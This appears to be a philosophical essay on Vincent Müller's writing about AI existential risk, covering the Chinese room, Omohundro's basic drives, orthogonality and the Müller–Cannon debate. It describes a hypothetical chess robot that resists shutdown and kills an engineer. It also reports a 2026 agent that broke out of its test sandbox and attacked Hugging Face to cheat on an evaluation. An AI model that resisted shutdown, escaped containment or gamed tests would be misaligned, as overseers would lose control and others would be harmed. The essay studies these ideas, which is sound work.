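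Müller cites Dreyfus, Searle and more recent cognitive science for the view that AI is unlikely to develop "full agency". Searle's argument is the Chinese room, which Müller describes in the 2025 chapter. Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a large book of rules. He receives Chinese writing, follows the rules and sends out replies indistinguishable from those of a competent Chinese speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. If so, it is probably not enough for goals either, because wanting to win at chess seems to require some idea of what winning is. Critics reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't, or that it would if sensors connected its words to the world. Searle answers that input from sensors would be "just more Chinese" to him.

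Dreyfus and the embodied school of cognitive science put more weight on the body, because they hold that thinking depends on acting in the world. People find out how soft or heavy an object is by touching and lifting it. A body also helps people keep track of what is part of them. Someone who reaches for a door handle sees the hand touch it and feels it at the same moment. The parts of a computer, by contrast, can be in one box or miles apart. This lends some support to Müller's suggestion that a superintelligence might have no individuality, in which case it would be unclear what people were supposed to befriend or confine.

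Searle grants that the Chinese room's replies are perfect, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine could do to people. Of these arguments, only the embodied view offers any reassurance about safety, because it suggests that a machine without a body would be worse at some things.

### Dangerous behaviour without feelings

The main reply to Müller is that a machine can be dangerous whether or not it has goals in his demanding sense. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, an excerpt from the preprint of his JETAI paper, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that an engineer will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. It would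 also resist an attempt to make it play checkers, because it would then play less chess. The robot doesn't need to enjoy winning or fear being switched off to behave this way.

Müller knew this line of argument, having published a general version of it by Bostrom, alongside a paper by Dreyfus, in *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (2012), a journal issue he edited. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues in his orthogonality thesis that almost any level of this skill can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows that a system could pursue a goal very effectively even if nothing in it clearly corresponded to human beliefs or desires. He also criticises Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels, noting that most people have good reason to file a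 tax return but would not normally be said to have a drive to do it.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who hopes that a machine without feelings would be harmless. It also weakens Müller's objection to friendly AI. If a utility function is enough to make a machine dangerous, a better one might be enough to make it safe, whether or not it amounts to a real goal. The reply doesn't settle his question about moral patients, because we can't tell from a machine's success at getting what it aims for whether it would suffer from failure.

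Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to the chess example on the grounds that a program will find harmful strategies only if its search already extends beyond chess. A program that can choose only between legal moves will never rob a bank. A military drone that could identify and kill combatants might well kill its opponent if it were taught chess, but the danger would come from its other abilities. Müller summarizes Omohundro's point as the claim that even a chess-playing agent can "very easily" become a serious threat. That is too strong, because the agent would also need a wide choice of actions and enough knowledge to use them.

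AI companies now build agents that have both. In 2026 these agents can carry out long software tasks, use the internet and exploit weaknesses in real computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its closed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. It was trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. The incident closely resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into computers to win more games.

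Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the agent had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. It was trying to complete a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut it down. His points count against calling the incident a singularity, but they support Omohundro and Bostrom, because an assigned task was enough to produce a harmful plan that nobody had asked for. The incident is not evidence for the drive to avoid being switched off, and it provides no evidence about feelings.

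The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes "thick" from "thin" agents. A thick agent can reflect on its reasons, take blame and be moved by suffering or joy, while a thin agent is simply "a thing that does something". Müller finds it tempting to say that current AI has no "real values", only preferences that it may act on. His 2014 doubt about full agency may still be correct if agency is understood as thick, but if it is understood as thin, AI has moved in the direction he thought unlikely, and without a body. Thin agency is enough to make AI dangerous to people, while thick agency matters for what people owe to machines.

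### Superiority without a single scale

Müller also writes that intelligence is "surely not a simple property with a one-dimensional metric", so calling a general AI intelligent "does not tell us much". Yet his argument for taking the risk seriously relies on a human "level" of intelligence and on possible agents "vastly superior to us", both of which appear to require the single scale he rejects.

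Some comparisons don't need one. In the 2025 chapter, Müller quotes a standard definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter of intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To turn this into one number, somebody has to decide how much each environment counts. The invented scores below cover only two abilities.

| | Science | Negotiation | Average if science counts double | Average if negotiation counts double |
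|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Machine B | 90 | 80 | 87 | 83 |

Machine A is more intelligent than the human if science counts double, but less intelligent if negotiation counts double. Machine B is more intelligent than the human under any weighting because it is better at both. So Müller can consistently say that an agent could be vastly superior to people, provided he means it would be better at nearly everything. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Müller quotes in 2016, likewise requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

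The idea that AI will one day pass the human level is harder to defend if intelligence consists of many separate abilities. On a single scale, AI that keeps improving must eventually pass that level. With separate abilities, it could overtake people in science this year and in negotiation 20 years later, but never in some other area. Progress in one area would then be weak evidence about the others. This is less of a problem for the argument from acceleration, which mainly requires machines to become good at designing AI, but such machines would not necessarily become good at everything else.

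Müller returned to the point several times. His 2018 German article, whose title means "To the Moon in 30 steps?", lists the assumptions under which faster computing would keep producing progress in AI, including that intelligence is one-dimensional and measurable. He calls these assumptions dubious. In the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligent agents as "totally-ordered", meaning that of any two agents, one must be at least as intelligent as the other. In the table, the human and Machine A cannot be ordered this way until somebody chooses the weights. The criticism applies better to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence as one axis of a graph, than to his definition of superintelligence.

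The risk depends more on a machine's mix of abilities than on their total. A machine that was much better than people at breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it negotiated poorly. Müller is therefore right that calling a system "intelligent" is not very informative, and it is more useful to ask what a particular system can do.

### Science or theology

All this leads Müller to doubt whether "rigorous work is even possible at this point". Researchers were speculating about something they knew very little about, and the AI of 2014 was not specific enough to narrow down the possibilities. He quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the former Singularity Institute, to "resist the temptation to spread quantifiers over all possible minds", that is, to be wary of claims about what every mind, or no mind, would do. Müller thinks the warning applies even more strongly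 to possible intelligent systems, which are a larger set than possible minds.

He adds that a superintelligence might be far more intelligent than the people studying it, which "seems to imply" that its ways must remain "unfathomable and uncontrollable" to humans, however much they knew about it. Religious believers have often called God's ways unfathomable, and Müller fears that the field may look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". In the 2020 encyclopedia entry he lists other religious undertones in discussions of superintelligence, such as all-knowing beings, radical change on a "latter day" and the promise of immortality.

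Müller admits that the step to "unfathomable" needs clarification. It also involves a claim about every possible mind above the human level, which is the kind of claim he has warned against. People can sometimes predict a result without following the reasoning that leads to it. A weak chess player, for example, cannot foresee a strong program's moves but can be almost certain of losing. "Uncontrollable" does not follow automatically either, since a prison can hold people who are cleverer than the guards.

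Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied a human brain, it may inherit human motives. And whatever its final goal, it will probably pursue some things that help achieve it, such as staying in existence. All three can fail, and the first holds only if designers can do what safety researchers are still trying to learn. But these arguments are more like philosophy than revelation, because people can examine them and find mistakes.

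Müller's own reason for continuing is that he and his colleagues "remain convinced that cautious progress is better than nothing". That is true only if the progress is real, because a confident mistake could be worse than admitting ignorance. In 2016 Müller added that the field might come to resemble "ideological fervour" as well as theology, and wrote that cautious progress is better than "rushing headlong into the dark". The later wording gives a stronger reason because it compares doing research with going ahead without any.

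Researchers now have something definite to study. After an incident like the one in July 2026, they can inspect what the agent did, run the test again and change one condition at a time, which was impossible with the imagined machines of 2014. This removes much of Müller's difficulty for existing systems, but less of it for superintelligence, because a far more capable system might work or behave differently.

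In the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller still asks how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is about AI and how much is about "an imagined technology". He reports that existential risk has become a mainstream topic and mentions an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that people who dismiss the danger are telling "survival stories" that are just as speculative. If that argument is right, his worry about speculation applies equally to anyone confident that superintelligence would be safe.

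## Müller's other editing and writing on AI risk

Müller's work on AI risk grew out of a broader interest in whether machines can think. In October 2011 he held the first Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki, with Dreyfus as a keynote speaker and Bostrom as an invited speaker. Its stated aim was a fresh look at the theoretical problems of AI, at a time when many people thought the classical approach, which treats thinking as computation with symbols, was inherently limited. The conference announcement mentions "social and ethical issues" only in passing.

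The journal *Minds and Machines* published five of the invited papers in 2012, including Bostrom's paper on the orthogonality thesis and the one with Dreyfus's comparison to the tree-climbing monkey. In his *Introduction* to the issue, Müller (2012) named the basic issues as "computation, cognition and ethics". Bostrom's paper came closest to ethics, though it was about which goals an intelligent agent might have, not what anyone ought to do. Müller called it "risky" to ignore the basic problems of AI on the grounds that the systems kept improving, but he meant a risk to the research, not to humanity.

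The second PT-AI conference met in Oxford in September 2013. Müller wrote the introduction to its proceedings in February 2015, between his two editorials on risk. Müller (2016), in *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, discusses a tweet that the philosopher Daniel Dennett sent from the conference: "It's getting interesting again." Müller says interest revived because AI had moved away from cognitive science, the study of how minds work, and because its long-term risks had begun to look like a serious concern.

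Müller divides the ethics of AI into "small" and "big". Small ethics covers effects such as surveillance, lost jobs, weapons and changes in how people see themselves. Big ethics covers very large effects on society and humankind. The labels are odd, because war and mass unemployment could affect billions of people. The division makes more sense if "small" means harm that leaves humans in charge, which would match the 2014 editorial's idea of risk as a loss of control.

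Müller also misreports his own survey in this introduction. He writes that 30% of the experts thought the outcome of high-level machine intelligence would be bad or very bad. The survey's figure, 31%, was the average probability respondents gave to such outcomes, not the share who expected them. That average could arise if every respondent was moderately worried, or if a minority was almost certain of disaster. The mistake barely weakens his argument that people should think about the matter now, since an average of 31% is also a good reason to do so.

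Müller expected the debate about risk to force philosophers back to classical questions, including how AI relates to cognitive science. He was largely right, since philosophers who discuss existential risk now argue about goals, agency and intelligence. His expectation about cognitive science has held up less clearly, because he himself attributes most later progress in AI to computing power, storage and money.

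### The 2016 book

*Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which Müller edited for Chapman & Hall, reprints the nine JETAI papers in 302 pages and adds two chapters. In one, Daniel Dewey looks for ways to end the existential risk from a "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would leave little time to notice and correct a mistake. The danger would also be hard to remove for good, because if one group built a safe system, that would not by itself stop another from building an unsafe one.

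Mark Bishop wrote the other new chapter, "The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI". He thinks machines will never reach superintelligence, so he sees no good reason to worry about existential risk. He would rather people worried about dangers they know are coming, such as the military use of AI.

In the 2016 editorial, Müller uses these two chapters to describe a divide he had not discussed in 2014, between "normal ethics", which stresses the challenges for AI, and "existential risks", which stresses the challenges for humanity. He thinks AI's critics and its actual successes are both likely to have something to teach about its long-term future. He writes that "we need to talk" and that, since both sides could be wrong, people should look into the consequences of superintelligence, as Bostrom does, while taking into account Bishop's arguments about its limits.

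This is sensible advice, but the two sides are less clearly opposed than Müller makes them. Bishop holds two separate views, that superintelligence will not happen and that military AI deserves more attention. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 can still think that weapons are the more urgent problem today.

Müller is also a little unfair to Bostrom when he complains that the existential-risk tradition dispenses with consciousness and meaning "in a footnote". Bostrom puts his remark about whether machines can really mean anything in a note, but he discusses consciousness in the main text of *Superintelligence*. He explains there that consciousness may matter greatly for moral questions, but that his subject is what causes superintelligence and what it would do. A critic can reject this reason for setting consciousness aside. Müller has a better case when he says that Bostrom leaves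 out embodied cognition, because the way bodies contribute to intelligence could affect what a machine without a body can do.

Bishop is the only contributor to the book who disputes the existential risk itself, although Brundage is sceptical about one of the proposed remedies.

Müller begins the 2016 editorial by calling the book "the first edited volume on the risks of AI". *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and colleagues, came out in 2012 and could also count as one. Müller's reference list includes a chapter from it by Yudkowsky on how to make AI friendly. But that collection assesses the whole idea of a singularity, and risk is only part of it, so the publisher's description of Müller's book as the first collection "dedicated to" the risks of AI is easier to defend. Even so, his JETAI issue came first if a special issue of a journal counts as an edited volume.

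Müller has since made a broader claim about the Oxford conference, AGI-Impacts. The 2016 editorial calls it the first conference on the risks of AI, but his 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the 2014 editorial for the statement that "the first conference on AI ethics" took place in 2012. AI ethics also includes privacy, bias and responsibility, which AGI-Impacts was not about.

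### Who read the papers

Müller says the publishers suggested the book because the JETAI issue was popular, with about 20,000 paper downloads from the journal's site in the first year. The view counts on the issue's contents page, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, support this figure. By 9 June 2015, about 14 months after most of the papers appeared online, the editorial and the nine papers had 22,431 views in total. That count includes full-text views on the site as well as PDF downloads.

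| | Views to 9 June 2015 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | 17,559 | 78% |
| Sandberg | 2,020 | 9% |
| Müller's editorial | 1,075 | 5% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 702 | 3% |
| The other six papers together | 1,075 | 5% |

Most of the interest was therefore in one paper. The median for the nine papers was 194 views, and Ben Goertzel's had only 52. Müller also writes that three of JETAI's five most downloaded papers came from the issue. The third most viewed item in the issue had only about 1,000 views, however, so a paper cannot have needed many readers to reach the top five.

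Views are a poor guide to influence on other researchers. By that date, CrossRef, a citation database, had recorded two citations each for Omohundro's paper and Kornai's, although Kornai's had only 62 views. These numbers are too small and too early to rank the papers, but they show that Omohundro's large audience had not yet led to many academic citations.

In 2021 JETAI published *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a systematic review by McLean, Read and colleagues. They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 records. After removing duplicates, applying their criteria and checking the reference lists of the articles they kept, they had 16 articles. Half were philosophical discussions, and five used some form of modelling. Brundage's paper was the only one of the 16 from Müller's issue.

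The total is low partly because McLean and colleagues left out books, editorials, conference papers and preprints, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences. They also left out articles that were only about AGI designs or arrival dates. None of these rules obviously excludes Omohundro's paper, so the search may have missed relevant work, as they admit.

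Only three of the 16 peer-reviewed articles in McLean and colleagues' small sample described what the AGI in question would do. The rest discussed AGI in general, which McLean and colleagues consider a serious weakness because most formal methods of risk assessment need a description of the system's tasks and goals. Müller had made a similar complaint seven years earlier, in 2014, when he wrote that the AI of the time was not specific enough to narrow down the possibilities.

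### Weapons as good news

Müller disagreed with Bishop about at least one military use of AI. In the year the book came out, he published two papers defending lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. One is titled "Autonomous killer robots are probably good news". He argues that such weapons would probably reduce suffering in war, would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes, and would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with the remote-controlled weapons armies already have.

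"Just war and robots' killings", the other paper, which he wrote with Thomas Simpson, defends autonomous weapons without adding up benefits and harms. The philosopher Rob Sparrow had objected that when such a weapon kills wrongly, there may be nobody to hold fairly responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that the main moral issue is whether the weapons redistribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. They think that some would, and conclude that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make them. They had already argued for regulation instead of a ban in a policy memo of November 2014.

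Müller's call for research into a 3% chance of disaster is compatible with his welcoming killer robots if the risk in the editorials is that humanity loses control of its fate. An army that sends out an autonomous weapon gives up control of particular attacks but keeps control of the war. The argument for killer robots also depends on comparing them with human soldiers and remote-controlled weapons, which kill civilians too. It does not answer Bishop's worry about military AI in general, because weapons that reduced suffering when a lawful army used them could increase it when others did.

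Müller has since moved some way towards that concern. In the 2026 encyclopedia entry he writes that the main threat is arguably the use of autonomous weapons in asymmetric conflicts or by non-state groups, including criminals. He is also less sure that these weapons improve accountability. He now says they might make it harder to identify and prosecute those responsible, though digital records could help. He still cites his 2016 argument but presents it as one side of a debate, and he thinks a total ban has become unlikely.

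### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller's most direct challenge to the usual case for existential risk came in a paper with Michael Cannon, which appeared online in 2021 and in the journal *Ratio* in 2022. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
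2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, but to a greater degree. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

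Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips, for example, could come to see that this was a poor aim in life. An intellect far better than a human's at nearly everything should be able to do so too.

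On another reading, both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Machines already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, but they are no threat to anyone because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and consider things like its power supply. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the frame of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no good reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

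This challenges the 2014 editorial, even though Müller's argument there did not depend on the orthogonality thesis. He relied on work such as Omohundro's, and he and Cannon now question how Omohundro's chess program would ever go from playing chess to getting money from a bank.

The weak point is the step from being able to reflect on goals to being safe. A machine might reflect and keep its goal, or see what was right and not care. Kornai's argument also had to show that a machine that knew what was right would do it. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation is possible, but that anyone who relies on this possibility is adding a premise that needs its own defence. But since the conclusion is only that there is a risk, its supporters need to show only a serious chance that a superintelligence would lack moral motivation.

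Moral reflection might not protect people even if it worked. Müller and Cannon say that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, a position they do not want to advocate, and that a superintelligence might reach the same conclusion. They suggest that extinction should probably not count as a "risk" if it really were the most ethical outcome, though most people would still want to know about it in advance.

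### Häggström's reply

Cannon invited criticism of the paper in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people take existential risk from AI seriously. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who had commented on an earlier draft, replied in detail in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence.

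He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to change that goal rarely if ever, because it can only compare goals by the standard of its present one. A machine built to maximise paperclips might make a billion of them if it kept this goal, but only a thousand if it switched to protecting ecosystems (the numbers are invented). By its own standard, it should not switch. Häggström describes one kind of exception. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy the machine and every paperclip it found, but promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the machine changed its goal, changing would produce more paperclips and the machine would agree.

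Häggström also answers the point about the Go program's two thoughts. The program could certainly consider whether killing all humans is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing them is not bad when it leaves the number of wins unchanged, and a highly intelligent system would avoid the false belief that it is. He thinks greater intelligence could make the system less likely to hold this belief, just as it makes people less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese.

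This works only if "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. Moral realists believe that some things are bad whatever anyone wants, and if they are right, a superintelligence might discover this and perhaps act on it. Häggström does not settle whether this would happen, but he does not think the possibility is enough to defeat the argument for existential risk.

Another difficulty is that Häggström protects his claim partly by definition. When a biologist asked why the machine could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. That is consistent, but it means that nobody can use the claim to predict what a real system will do without knowing its goal, which even an engineer may not know. Häggström still has the stronger argument, because people who warn of existential risk need to show only that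 a powerful system could plausibly have a harmful goal and keep it.

The behavior of AI agents in 2026 also gives his view some support. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July went far outside its test to cheat on it, so it widened the frame of its problem while still pursuing the task it already had. It was not a superintelligence, and a more capable system might reflect more. But the incident shows that a system can have one of the two abilities without the other, which Müller and Cannon had doubted.

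### Müller's view in 2026

Müller and Cannon acknowledged that they might be wrong. They wrote that existential risk was worth investigating because so much was at stake, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage even without a singularity. In the revised encyclopedia entry, Müller summarizes their argument in one sentence, attributes it to "some authors", and notes that others have defended the orthogonality thesis.

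Müller is now more impressed by the technology than he was in 2014. He expects a change as fundamental as the industrial revolution if progress continues as it did in early 2026, though he calls it an open question whether AI is on course for general intelligence. He describes technical work on AI safety as highly important for society but does not want AI ethics to be only about risk. Some of the harms are already happening, and he thinks the field should also describe a future "worth wanting".

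The conversation he called for in 2016 has gone only partly as he hoped. He reports that the "battle lines" among writers on existential risk seem to have hardened, though there is more movement in the discussion of AI risk in general. He advises sceptical philosophers to acknowledge that they might be wrong, so the discussion can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. Unlike the 2014 editorial, the entry gives no example of such a low probability. He also mentions the worry about "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss should outweigh smaller but far more certain benefits, and concludes that taking too much risk and being too cautious both have downsides.
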